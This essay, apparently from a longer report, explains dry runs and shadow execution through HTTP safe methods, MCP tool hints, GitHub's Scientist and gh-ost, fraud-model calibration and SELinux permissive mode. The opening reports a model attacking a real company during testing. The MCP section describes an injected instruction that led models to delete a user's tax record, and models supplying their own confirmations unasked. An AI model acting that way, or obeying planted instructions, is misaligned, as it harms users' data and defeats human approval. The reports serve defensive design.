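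I think the evidence supports the claim for some models but not others. The internal research model became more dangerous when it believed its surroundings were simulated. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, so correcting a false belief about reality would not have helped.

Testers can tell the agent that it is in a test without claiming that nothing is real. They can list the systems it may touch, warn it that anything else it reaches may be real, and give it a working command for ending the run. None of this blocks the agent's access to real systems, so before the run starts, testers should also close the network and check that it is closed by trying to reach the internet from the agent's machine.

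## Can a caller rely on a tool's statement that it changes nothing?

A web browser can't inspect the code of the server it contacts, so it judges whether a request is harmless by the request's method. The method is a word at the start of the request, such as GET, which fetches a page, or DELETE, which removes something. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for the web's basic protocol, defines a method as safe if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, but POST, which usually submits a form, is not.

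This definition covers only what the client asks for. The protocol doesn't prevent a programmer from writing a server that deletes an account when it receives a GET request. According to the standard in force in 2005, reproduced in *rfc2616 sec9*, nobody could ensure that a server had no side effects. *HTTP*, a textbook by Gourley, Totty and colleagues (2002), left the matter to web developers.

Software relies on the label anyway, because the label makes some automation possible. According to MDN, browsers can fetch pages in advance on the assumption that safe requests do no harm. The IETF draft *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) labels its new method safe and idempotent so that programs can store responses and retry failed requests automatically.

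### Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a Windows program that made pages appear to load faster. According to Gruber (2005), it tried to fetch the content behind every link on a page before the user clicked any of them. Many web applications had links such as "delete this" that sent an ordinary GET request. Jason Fried of the software company 37signals warned that Google was "essentially clicking every link on the page".

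Some developers had protected these links with a script in the page that showed a pop-up question, such as "Are you sure you want to delete this?", when a person clicked. Freitag's *Potential Problems with Google Web Accelerator* relays Fried's warning that the accelerator requested the link's address without running the script, so the deletion went ahead.

The news site eWeek reported that a few users of Basecamp and Backpack, two 37signals applications, complained of deleted accounts, and that 37signals began blocking the accelerator. Google said it would notify the owners of affected sites and work on a solution in the accelerator.

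Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Under the standard, GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve information, so Google seemed entitled to treat the links as harmless. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, replied that another standard defines "SHOULD NOT" as allowing exceptions for valid reasons. Bicking argued that unsafe links were as old as the web and that it was unrealistic to expect people to fix old, unmaintained applications.

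The accelerator also made rare exceptions more dangerous. A person follows a few links and usually reads them first, so a delete link on a page may do no harm for years. A program that follows every link will trigger it on its first visit.

The quickest protection was on the server. The accelerator marked its advance requests with the word "prefetch", and Signal vs. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) advised developers to refuse any request with that mark. The server was better placed to do this than the accelerator because its developers knew which links deleted things.

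### Four hints for AI agents

AI agents now face the browser's problem with a much wider range of actions. Many of them call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. A server offers the tools, and a host, such as a chat application or coding assistant, runs the language model and forwards its calls. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description, a list of the arguments it accepts and up to four optional hints, each of which is true or false:

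- readOnlyHint: the tool changes nothing.
- destructiveHint: the tool may delete or overwrite something.
- idempotentHint: repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect.
- openWorldHint: the tool deals with outside systems.

The specification requires hosts to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool with no hints counts as destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how MCP software handles dangerous calls, reports both rules.

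Trofimov and Novikov, who catalogued how agents' effects go wrong, also counted how often servers use the hints. In July 2026 they contacted all 9,234 servers in the official MCP registry that had a remote address and asked each for its list of tools, without calling any of them. Slightly more than half listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

A hint's presence doesn't show that somebody considered that particular tool, because the hint may come from a template. One publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Across all the tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four. Without Pipeworx, those figures fall to 52.8% and 30.3%.

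The hint about whether a tool is destructive is even less informative than its frequency suggests. Servers set it on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools they also marked as read-only, where it has no meaning. They marked only 3.1% of tools as destructive, and excluding Pipeworx barely changes this figure.

None of the four hints can indicate that a tool has a dry run, because each hint applies to every call and a dry run is only one way of calling the tool. Suppose the account-closing script becomes an MCP tool with an argument called dry_run. Its author has to mark the tool as destructive, since it can close accounts, and that mark also applies to calls that only preview the closures. A host that requires approval for every call to a destructive tool will therefore require it for every preview. The author can explain the argument in the tool's description, but the host's software has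 no standard way to recognise it. Kubernetes' declaration for webhooks does cover this case, with the value NoneOnDryRun.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Language models choose tools mainly by reading their descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in the programming language Python. They define an undeclared side effect with sets. If E is the set of effects that the code has and C is the set that the description discloses, the tool has an undeclared side effect when

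E ⊄ C, that is, when at least one effect in E is missing from C.

The condition works in only one direction. Listing an effect the tool doesn't have may discourage people from using it, but can't leave them unaware of a change.

To compare so many tools, the researchers built a checker that uses a language model. For each tool, the checker collects the main function, the functions it calls and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network. It then asks the model whether the description and code are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent, because models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. If the two answers conflict, a third request decides between them.

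The checker found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the main problem was an undeclared side effect. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the code could do.

The real number of mismatches may be somewhat higher. When the researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 unflagged ones by hand, they found that 8 of the flagged tools were consistent and 5 of the unflagged ones were not. Because the checker had passed about 15,000 tools, an error rate of 5 in 200 would mean nearly 400 missed mismatches. Correcting for both kinds of error would give a total of about 2,200, although an estimate based on five errors is rough.

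Some of the cases are serious. One tool's description states that the user must approve each order before it is submitted to a financial exchange, but the code submits orders without asking. Another tool is supposed to convert "local" PDF files to text, but it uploads them to an outside service. A third is supposed only to repeat a message, but it adds a secret key to the reply.

Not all of these mismatches are deliberate. A developer may add a feature and forget to update the description, or describe a feature before writing it. Because 8.27% of servers accounted for 60.3% of the mismatches, a host's developers could avoid many of them by choosing servers carefully.

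### Servers and hosts that leave the question to each other

Even an accurate hint is useful only if somebody acts on it. Yao and colleagues examined 1,000 server repositories from the official registry and 41 host programs, made up of 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

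Two language models classified a sample of tools by reading their code, and a third resolved disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with the assigned type of confirmation for 58 of 60 tools. The researchers then estimated what happens, by default, before a destructive tool acts:

| What the server does first | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it sets no destructive hint | 70% |
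| Nothing, but it sets the destructive hint | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but acts anyway if the host can't pass on the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

The split between the first two rows is uncertain, but their total of 90% is more reliable (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%).

By default, 32 of the 41 hosts, including all 16 software kits, had no approval step for an ordinary tool call. Seven asked the user for approval, though one of them, the code editor VS Code, didn't ask for tools marked as read-only. OpenAI's Codex CLI used the hints to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code left the decision to a language model. Setting the destructive hint made no difference in the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code.

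Some server developers assume that the host application will ask the user to approve destructive calls. The developers of a server for mapping software skip their own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". But when Yao and colleagues paired the sampled destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval.

They also calculated that the share without approval would fall to 5.4% if every host asked for approval unless a hint marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. The remaining tools would be destructive ones whose own hints made them look harmless, although some of these may be honest disagreements about what is destructive. Across all 41 hosts, the figure rises to at least 10.6% when it includes destructive tools that the automated search missed.

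Users would also see many more prompts. Among tools the search had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the applications would ask the user about 82.6% of pairs instead of 32.5%. Accurate hints on harmless tools would reduce this number. But the same rule would give tool authors an incentive to mark destructive tools as harmless, since users would see fewer interruptions.

### A dry_run argument that the model can switch off

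In 8.9% of the destructive tools, the server asks for a confirmation that the model can provide. Typically, the tool won't act unless an argument called "confirm" is set to true. Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server that deletes notes. In 135 of 160 runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set confirm to true on its first call, before the server had asked and without consulting the user. No harm followed because the user had requested the deletion, but the argument did not record a second decision by anyone.

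The researchers then hid an instruction in the list of notes, telling the model to delete a tax record that the user had not mentioned. Of five inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the record, and the other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs. When the server required no confirmation, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. When the server required confirmation and the hidden instruction didn't mention this, 127 of 169 attempts still succeeded because the models added the confirmation themselves. The requirement stopped some deletions, but it depended on the judgement of a model that the hidden instruction had already misled.

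An argument called dry_run has the same weakness, and Yao and colleagues put it in the same class if the model can set it to false. Suppose the account-closing tool has this form:

```
close_accounts(accounts, dry_run=True)
```

If a model leaves the argument out, the default value ensures that it gets a preview, but the model can still close the accounts by writing `dry_run=False`. The server receives a valid request and can't determine whether a person decided to close them.

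Some servers return a code with the preview and require that code for the real run. This proves that a preview took place, but not that anyone read it, since the model receives the code and can send it back. The code would be stronger evidence if the user received it somewhere the model can't read, such as on a separate approval page.

In a better design, the host sets `dry_run` instead of the model. The host can remove `dry_run` from the arguments the model sees and add `dry_run=True` to every call, overwriting any value the model supplies. When the user approves the preview, the host sends the same call with `dry_run=False`. This works only if the model has no other route to the service, such as a command line with the user's password.

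This settles who decides whether a run is real, but as with any dry-run flag, the server still has to honour it.

### Labels that something checks

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, make the best case for declarations. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop for testing AI agents, and gave every tool one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
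|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user's approval |

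The labels classify tools by their consequences. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may read it, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox. Each tool also has a flag for idempotence and a list of the data it reads and changes, such as a specific calendar event.

A verifier program uses these declarations to check a record of an agent's calls. It replays the calls on a fresh copy of the simulated world and looks for three violations: a destructive call without approval, a repeated write that isn't idempotent, and a write to data that the agent hadn't read. It doesn't need a person or language model to judge the result.

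The declarations can also reveal unnecessary calls. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote deliberately wasteful solutions to their tasks, averaging 4.52 calls where 2.11 were enough. Another program used the declarations to find calls that it could drop, combine or reorder, and it reduced every solution to the minimum number of calls. It assumed, like Google's accelerator, that the number of reads made no difference, but unlike the accelerator it accepted a change only after a replay had reached the same final state without new errors.

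Training on correct examples raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, from 53% to 99% on 498 office tasks. The original model made 94 destructive calls without approval, and the first trained version made none.

But the caution did not carry over to new tools. In the online shop, which the model had never seen in training, the original model made 7 unapproved payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. The versions trained on examples made between 19 and 64, even though most of them completed more tasks than the original. They seem to have learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before any destructive action.

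In most of these versions, the model didn't see the labels. When the researchers wrote the labels into the tools' descriptions and varied the tools' names in training, unapproved calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The verifier used the same labels to count violations in both the office and the shop. For models this small, the labels were much more useful to a program checking the calls than to the model itself.

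The verifier checks the agent against the labels but doesn't check that the labels are true. If someone labelled the payment tool as "read", an unapproved payment would no longer count as a destructive call. Trusting the labels is reasonable in EffectWorld, where the same people wrote the tools and the labels. An MCP host gets its tools from strangers, so it also needs to check the labels.

A host needs evidence before it accepts a tool's "read-only" label, because the user could lose an account if the label is wrong. It can accept a "destructive" label without evidence, since a mistake there only gives the user an unnecessary prompt.

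A host can test a tool's "read-only" label by enforcing it. The host can run the tool with credentials that permit reading but not changes, in a container without network access. If the label is false, the tool fails with an error when it tries to change something. The host still needs the label to choose the right restrictions for each tool. Without it, the host would have to restrict every tool, including those that need to make changes, or restrict none.

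This works fully only for tools that run on the user's own machine. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the user can still give it a read-only key, and the service that holds the user's data will enforce that limit. But neither the user nor the host can check what the server does with the data after reading it.

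## How does shadow execution help to replace a running system?

A company that replaces its own service is better placed than someone who calls another party's tool, because it controls both versions and the old one is still answering requests. Engineers can therefore give the new version the same requests and compare the answers.

Tests written in advance can't replace shadow runs. GitHub's *Scientist* (2016), which introduces a software library for shadow runs, gives one reason: old systems accumulate faulty data, users come to rely on how the system handles it, and nobody writes tests for faults they don't know about.

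### How GitHub replaced its merge code

GitHub is a website where programmers store projects in Git and combine their changes. When someone presses the Merge button, GitHub's servers combine two versions of a project or report a conflict if the changes are incompatible. GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how the company replaced the script that did this, which wrote temporary files to disk, with code that used a library called libgit2 and worked in memory.

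The engineers installed both versions on the live servers and began the shadow run with 1% of requests. For each of these requests, the program ran the old and the new code in random order and gave the user the old code's result. It caught any error the new code raised, compared the two results and logged the differences.

Most of the early mismatches were merges where the old code timed out and the new code finished. The rest came from timestamps, because the two versions ran one after the other and each recorded its own time. The timestamp mismatches disappeared when the engineers passed the same time to both versions.

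They then raised the share of requests and spent four days working through the mismatches and slow runs that the program had logged overnight. Some of the faults were in the new code, which in one case reported thousands of conflicts in a simple merge because its developers had left out a step in finding the common ancestor of the two versions.

Other faults were in the old code, which had accepted a broken file with 768 conflicts as a clean merge. Git's merge program reports the number of conflicts as its exit code, and the command line keeps only the remainder after division by 256. Since 768 is three times 256, the remainder was zero, which means "no conflicts". A mismatch shows only that the versions differ, so somebody has to check which one is wrong.

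After the fixes, the shadow run covered every merge for 24 hours without a mismatch or a slow run. The engineers then switched all users to the new code and deleted the old. The replacement took about five days of part-time work.

GitHub (2023) reports a steady stream of support requests from users whose own copy of Git could complete merges that the website refused. A shadow run measures agreement with the old system, and GitHub's old script already differed from Git's usual behaviour, so matching it couldn't ensure the result that users expected.

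GitHub later used shadow runs to replace libgit2 also. One of them covered rebases, which move a series of changes onto a newer version of a project. Engineers first compared the old and new code on every open proposal in GitHub's own main project. The shadow run then performed more than 730,000 rebases for 0.5% of users. The old code took 2.56 hours in total, and the new code took less than ten minutes.

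### Copying in the network or inside the program

Engineers can also copy requests before they reach either version, which is called request mirroring. Istio, a program that manages network traffic in a cluster, can do this without any change to the service's code. Istio's *Mirroring* describes the copies as "fire and forget" because Istio discards the candidate's responses. The user doesn't wait for them. Cane (2026) recommends the technique for moving to a new platform, where the two versions may have no code in common.

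The candidate's errors don't appear in the usual measurements of what users experience, because nobody receives its responses. Traefik's *Traffic Mirroring* advises engineers to monitor the candidate's logs and error rates separately, copy a small share of the traffic at first, raise it in steps to 100%, and only then start a canary release. Error rates don't reveal wrong answers that look normal, so engineers also have to save both versions' responses and compare them request by request.

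Istio adds "-shadow" to the host name in each copied request. The candidate could treat this as a dry-run flag, but the services it calls don't automatically receive the flag, because each request from the candidate carries the host name of the service being called.

Traefik's mirror sends the candidate the full request, including the headers, which often contain the user's login token. A candidate with that token can act as the user on any service that accepts it. Neither Traefik's promise of validation "without any risk to users" nor Microsoft's claim of "zero impact" accounts for what the candidate shares with the live system.

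The merge migration instead used Scientist, a library that runs both versions inside the live program. A programmer can wrap a single function in it, such as the check that decides whether a user may read a project, and the library compares the two versions. However, the user has to wait for both versions to run. According to the manual that Debian distributes with Scientist, the library catches errors in the new version but doesn't protect users from timeouts.

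This could have mattered in the merge migration, where libgit2 took more than 8 seconds on some conflicts that the old code reported in 3 milliseconds. Anyone waiting for such a merge during the shadow run would have waited for both versions to finish. The manual recommends running a risky candidate on a small share of requests, so that a user who hits a timeout can reload the page and will probably avoid the experiment.

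### Outputs that differ by chance

Two correct versions can give different answers to the same request. The answer may contain a random choice, or the data may change between the two runs. If engineers investigated every such difference, they would have little time for the real faults.

Twitter's tool Diffy (2015) measures this noise by sending each request to the candidate and to two copies of the old version. Any difference between the two old copies must be noise, because they run the same code. Diffy compares how often the old copies differ from each other with how often the candidate differs from one of them, and ignores a difference if the two rates are about the same.

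Suppose a shop tests a new version of its product pages on 10,000 requests. Each page shows a price and a recommended product, which the old version picks partly at random. The numbers of differing responses might be as follows, if no response differs in both fields:

| Field | Old copy against old copy | Candidate against old copy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended product | 800 | 820 | 20 |
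| Price | 2 | 32 | 30 |
| Either field | 802 | 852 | 50 |

Two counts of around 800 typically differ by about 40 through chance, so the excess of 20 in the recommendations is no evidence of a fault. The price counts would typically differ by only about 6 through chance, so their excess of 30 needs an explanation. Diffy counts each kind of difference separately because a single total, as in the bottom row, would have hidden the wrong prices. An excess of 50 in about 800 could easily be chance.

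Discarding the requests on which the two old copies disagree does not remove all false alarms. Twitter gives the example of a field that is randomly true or false. The old copies agree on half of the requests, and the candidate differs from them by chance on half of those, so 25% of all requests would still raise a false alarm.

The subtraction has a blind spot, which the same example reveals. Let p be the probability that the old version returns "true" and q the probability that the candidate does. If the answers are independent, two old copies differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the candidate differs from an old copy with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The excess is

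p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − 2p(1 − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p).

If p is one half, the excess is zero whatever q is. A broken candidate that always returns "true" would therefore pass, but counting how often each version returns "true" would expose it.

Scientist has no second copy of the old version, but its manual suggests a similar precaution, which is to begin with an experiment that runs the old code on both sides of the comparison. This shows how many mismatches to expect from changes in the data alone.

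Language models are an extreme case. If a model words its answer differently almost every time, two copies of the old model will disagree on nearly 100% of requests, and a worse replacement can't disagree with the old model much more often. Engineers who replace a model therefore have to compare something that varies less, such as which tool the model called and what amount it passed to that tool.

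Shadow runs also have to test a conversation one turn at a time. The user replies to what the live model wrote, so each of the candidate's answers has to continue the live model's conversation, and the run can't show how a conversation with the candidate would have gone.

### Requests that change something

Suppose the company with the dormant accounts replaces its billing service, and a customer cancels a subscription with 54 euros left on it. The live service records the cancellation and refunds the money through the bank. If the candidate receives a copy of the cancellation request and can access the same bank, the customer gets two refunds.

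The makers of both comparison tools warn about this. GitHub states that Scientist is not for code with side effects, and calls a candidate that writes to the same database as the old code "dangerous and incorrect". Its manual adds that Scientist can't guarantee that the candidate will run every time, so changes that depend on it would be incomplete. Twitter's *Diffy* says that the tool ignores POST, PUT and DELETE requests unless an engineer sets the `allowHttpSideEffects` option. This default doesn't protect against a GET link that deletes something.

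Scientist's rule is only a warning, since the library doesn't check what the candidate does. One example in the manual, meant to illustrate an unrelated feature, wraps two versions of a function called "destroy" in an experiment. If both versions delete the same thing, the experiment would try to delete it twice.

GitHub's merge migration also seems to break GitHub's stated rule of using Scientist only on read operations. In the code GitHub published, the candidate saves a new version of the project in the live storage. This was probably harmless because users don't see a saved version until a branch, Git's name for a line of development, points to it. The candidate stopped before the commit point, which was moving the branch.

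Engineers can treat writes in four ways:

| What happens to the cancellation | What this protects | What goes untested |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies it to the candidate | The database and the bank | All the code that cancels and refunds |
| The candidate writes to a separate database | The live database, but not the bank | How the candidate and other programs compete for the same records |
| A stub, a program that imitates the bank, answers the candidate | The customer's money, but not the live database | The bank's real refusals and delays |
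| The candidate's intended writes go into a log, which engineers compare with the live system's | The database and the bank | Whether the database would accept the writes |

A separate database must match the live one. If the candidate receives 10% of requests, its database misses nine out of ten changes. It may then show a balance of 54 euros for a customer who has already had her refund, and the comparison will report a mismatch that the candidate's code did not cause. The simplest remedy is to start with identical data and copy every write. Cortex's *Requests mirroring to secondary cluster* describes such an arrangement for a system that stores measurements. In this arrangement, clients always get their answers from the first cluster.

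When engineers replace a database, Scientist's manual recommends that the live program write to both the old and the new one, and that engineers compare the two whenever the program reads. It also recommends scripts that find and repair differences. The program should keep writing to both for some time after the switch, so that the engineers can go back to the old database without losing data.

A stub can give more realistic replies in a shadow run than in an ordinary dry run. The live service has just requested the same refund from the bank, so the stub can pass the bank's real reply to the candidate. If the candidate asks for 45 euros instead of 54, the reply won't match its request, but by then the engineers have found the mistake.

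Comparing intended writes catches faults that comparing responses would miss. Both versions may answer "refund accepted" when one would pay 54 euros and the other 45. Logging writes instead of making them is awkward if the candidate reads back what it wrote, because the change isn't in the database. To avoid this, engineers can, for example, log only the calls to the bank and send the database changes to a separate copy of the database.

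Shadow execution can also test the tools that AI agents use. The program agentgateway forwards agents' requests to their tools and can copy those requests to a second server. An example in its documentation copies half of them. If a tool sends emails and the second server uses the real mail service, some recipients will get the same email twice. This setup can test a new tool server but not a new model, because the live model chose every request.

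### Trial runs for changing a database table

Adding a column to a large table can block other changes to it until MySQL finishes. GitHub built a tool called gh-ost to avoid this. It creates an empty "ghost" table with the new structure and copies the rows into it a few at a time. Meanwhile, it reads MySQL's log of changes and applies users' changes in the original table to the ghost table. Once the ghost table is up to date, gh-ost swaps it with the original, and this swap is the commit point.

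gh-ost performs a dry run unless the operator adds the option `--execute`. According to GitHub's *gh-osc* (2016), an early manual, the dry run tests whether the migration is valid and the new table can be created, without touching any data. Forgetting the option is therefore harmless, whereas mistyping Kubernetes' dry-run parameter can cause a real change. The current manual, GitHub's *gh-ost*, recommends this dry run before every migration of the main database.

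The option `--test-on-replica` goes much further by running the entire migration on a replica, a second server that continuously repeats the main database's changes. GitHub's *Testing on replica* explains that gh-ost then stops the replica's updates, swaps the tables and immediately swaps them back. The operator can compare the two tables at leisure, but has to delete the ghost table and restart the updates afterwards. The manual warns against confusing this option with `--migrate-on-replica`, which leaves the new table in place.

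GitHub's *gh-ost* (2016) describes how the company ran the test on several replicas that served no users. It migrated every production table there, one after another. Each migration made a trivial change that left the table's structure as it was, so the old and new tables should have had identical contents. GitHub checked this with a checksum of all the data. It completed thousands of these migrations before it tried gh-ost on a main database.

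The tests gave good evidence that gh-ost copies data correctly under a real stream of changes. They couldn't show whether a particular change, such as converting a text column to numbers, would damage the data. GitHub also concedes that a migration on a replica is not exactly like one on the main database.

### How much agreement proves

A shadow run without a single mismatch doesn't prove that the candidate never differs from the live system. If the true mismatch rate is p and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no mismatch in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

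(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance.

After 100,000 shadow requests without a mismatch, the bound on the mismatch rate is 0.003%. At that rate, a candidate serving 50 million requests a day could still answer 1,500 of them differently from the running system. Lowering the bound to one mismatch a day would take 150 million requests without a mismatch, or three full days of traffic. The engineers also have to start counting again after each change to the candidate, because the earlier requests tested different code.

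The formula assumes zero mismatches, which is unrealistic for noisy outputs. In the product page example, the 20 extra differences in recommendations could occur without any fault, but also with a fault that affects nearly 1% of requests.

The assumption that requests are independent is often a bigger problem. If one customer's program sends the same request 60,000 times, those requests test little more than a single one would. The bound also applies only to traffic like the sample, and rare requests tend to come in bursts that a short run can miss. Suppose the billing service renews annual subscriptions on the first of the month, and the candidate gets every renewal wrong. A shadow run from the 10th to the 12th contains no renewals and finds no mismatch. On the first of the next month, two million renewals fail, more than a thousand times as many as the bound allowed.

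Even a representative sample may contain too few requests of a given kind. If 30 of the 100,000 requests are refunds in a foreign currency and all 30 match, up to about 10% of such refunds could still go wrong. A small sample would almost certainly miss a merge with exactly 768 conflicts. Engineers can calculate the bound for each kind of request separately, copy all the rare requests and a sample of the common ones, and continue the shadow run past the end of the month.

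Diffy is based on the premise that two versions are equivalent if they give similar responses to a "sufficiently large and diverse set of requests". The 3/n bound depends only on the size of that set, not on its diversity.

The bound also covers only differences that the comparison can detect. Scientist lets engineers ignore mismatches they already know about, so that new ones stand out. Its manual warns that if any of these ignore rules remain at the end, the candidate is guaranteed to behave differently from the old code, even if the count of mismatches is zero.

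## How does shadow execution calibrate a system before it may act?

Merging two files has a correct result, so GitHub's engineers could aim for no mismatches. A fraud model will always make some mistakes, so before letting it block payments, the bank has to decide which mistakes it can accept. A shadow run helps the bank calibrate the model in two senses. Calibrating a threshold means choosing the score at which the system acts. Calibrating probabilities means checking that the model's probabilities match how often the event happens, and correcting them if they don't. If a model gives each of 1,000 payments a 30% chance of fraud, about 300 of them should turn out to be fraudulent.

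### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the bank's candidate model scores 10,000 payments in a shadow run, and 200 of them later prove fraudulent. The bank is considering two rules, which would hold for review every payment that scores at least 0.5 or at least 0.2:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments held | 240 | 680 |
| Frauds caught | 140 | 180 |
| Frauds missed | 60 | 20 |
| False alarms | 100 | 500 |
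| Review time, at five minutes each | 20 hours | 57 hours |

The lower threshold catches 40 more frauds but raises 400 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs more than ten times as much as a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm costs 20 euros in staff time and lost goodwill. If a missed fraud costs 80 euros, the mistakes cost 6,800 euros in total at the higher threshold and 11,600 at the lower one. If a missed fraud costs 300 euros, the totals are 20,000 and 16,000, and the lower threshold is better.

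The review load can rule out a threshold whatever the costs. If the 10,000 payments are one day's traffic and the reviewers can work a combined 40 hours a day, they will fall further behind every day at the lower threshold. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation evaluates medical models, using measures such as the number of alerts per shift, the time needed to evaluate each alert, and the cost of each false positive and false negative. The institute calculates these on past data before it runs a model silently.

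The miss rate depends on only the 200 frauds among the 10,000 cases. Missing 20 of them gives a measured rate of 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 15%. The threshold that performs best on these cases may also do so partly by chance, so the bank should check it on later payments that weren't used to choose it.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which payments were fraudulent. ezrules, which applies fraud rules to transactions, can run a new version of a rule in shadow but has no correct answers to compare it with. In an example in ezrules' *Shadow Deployment*, the candidate rule would hold 612 of 4,820 transactions, whereas the live rule holds 391. The bank learns that its reviewers would have 57% more work, but not whether the extra transactions held are fraudulent. ezrules also discards any error in the candidate without reporting it. If a transaction lacks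 a field that the candidate needs, no result appears, so the documentation suggests comparing the number of results with the number of transactions.

### Checking the probabilities

With reliable probabilities, the bank could work out the threshold from its costs alone. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, M the cost of a missed fraud and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the payment through costs p × M on average, and holding it costs (1 − p) × F, if we ignore the cost of reviewing real frauds. Holding is cheaper when

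p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

With F at 20 euros and M at 80, the system should hold the payment if p is above 0.2. But the table showed that at these costs, a threshold of 0.2 was much more expensive than the other threshold.

The formula is right, but the model's probabilities are too high. The model gave 440 payments a chance of fraud between 20% and 50%, so at least 88 of them should have been fraudulent, but only 40 (9%) were. The bank can correct this by treating any score in that range as a chance of fraud of about 9%. In practice, it would use narrower ranges and draw a calibration plot, which compares the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside medical records, provides such plots for 12 models, on both past data and silent runs.

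Correcting the probabilities in this way leaves the order of the payments unchanged. A model can therefore keep ranking cases well and still need its probabilities recalibrated. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, one of which found that calibration deteriorated while ranking remained relatively stable.

A change in how often the event occurs can have this effect. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports a silent run in May and June 2020 on 375 chest X-ray examinations. The patient deteriorated within 96 hours after 10.1% of these examinations, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. A model calibrated to the earlier rate would overstate the risk on average, unless the X-rays showed that the new patients were less ill.

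### Security rules that only report

A website can send browsers a Content Security Policy, which W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021) defines as a way for developers to control what a page can fetch or execute. A strict policy may stop a malicious script, but it may also stop a payment form that the developers forgot to list. They can test the policy by sending it in the Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header. The browser then loads everything as before and reports what the policy would have blocked. MDN Web Docs' *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* warns that the browser sends no reports unless the policy contains a report-to directive saying where to send them, so a developer who leaves it out could wrongly conclude that the policy would block nothing.

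SELinux, a security component of Linux, checks what programs do against a policy. In permissive mode, it logs the actions that the policy forbids but lets them happen. The Android Open Source Project's *Write SELinux policy* explains that this reveals more violations than enforcement would. To read a file, a program typically searches a directory, opens the file and then reads it. If the policy forbids all three steps and SELinux enforces it, the program fails at the directory search, and the log contains one denial. The administrator has to permit the search and run the program again to discover that it can't open the file either. In permissive mode, the program continues after each violation, so a single run reveals all three.

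Permissive mode can also log violations that would never occur under enforcement, because some programs behave differently when they are blocked. For example, a program that can't open its settings file may fall back on built-in defaults. If permissive mode lets it open the file, it may then contact a server listed there, which the policy also forbids.

A logged violation also doesn't show whether the rule or the program is at fault. The tool audit2allow converts logged denials into rules that permit the same actions. The Android Open Source Project's *Validate SELinux* gives an example in which the suggested rule would let a storage program write to the memory of the operating system's core, which it calls "a glaring security hole". Device-specific rules should make up 5–10% of an Android device's policy, but on two manufacturers' devices they made up 50% and 40%. Rewriting the policies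 removed many permissions without loss of function. The project thinks many of these permissions probably came from adding audit2allow's suggestions indiscriminately.

The logs are also a poor basis for a table of false alarms. According to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode*, each denial appears only once in permissive mode, so a violation that happens 5,000 times a day looks like one that happened once. Android limits the rate of messages after the device has started, though an administrator can lift the limit. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* says that some denials may never be logged, because programs often probe for more access than they need and recording these harmless attempts would fill the log.

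A true shadow run leaves the live system in charge, but switching a whole computer to permissive mode suspends the rules that were already protecting it. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* describes how to limit this risk by making a single process permissive while SELinux still enforces the policy on everything else. A website can avoid the problem by sending its existing policy as enforced and the new one as report-only. Google Cloud's similar dry-run mode for organisation-wide policies logs violations of a new policy without blocking them.

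The Android project considers two weeks a reasonable time to keep a whole device in permissive mode. It recommends enforcing the policy as early as possible after that and dealing with the remaining faults as they come in.

### Silent trials in hospitals

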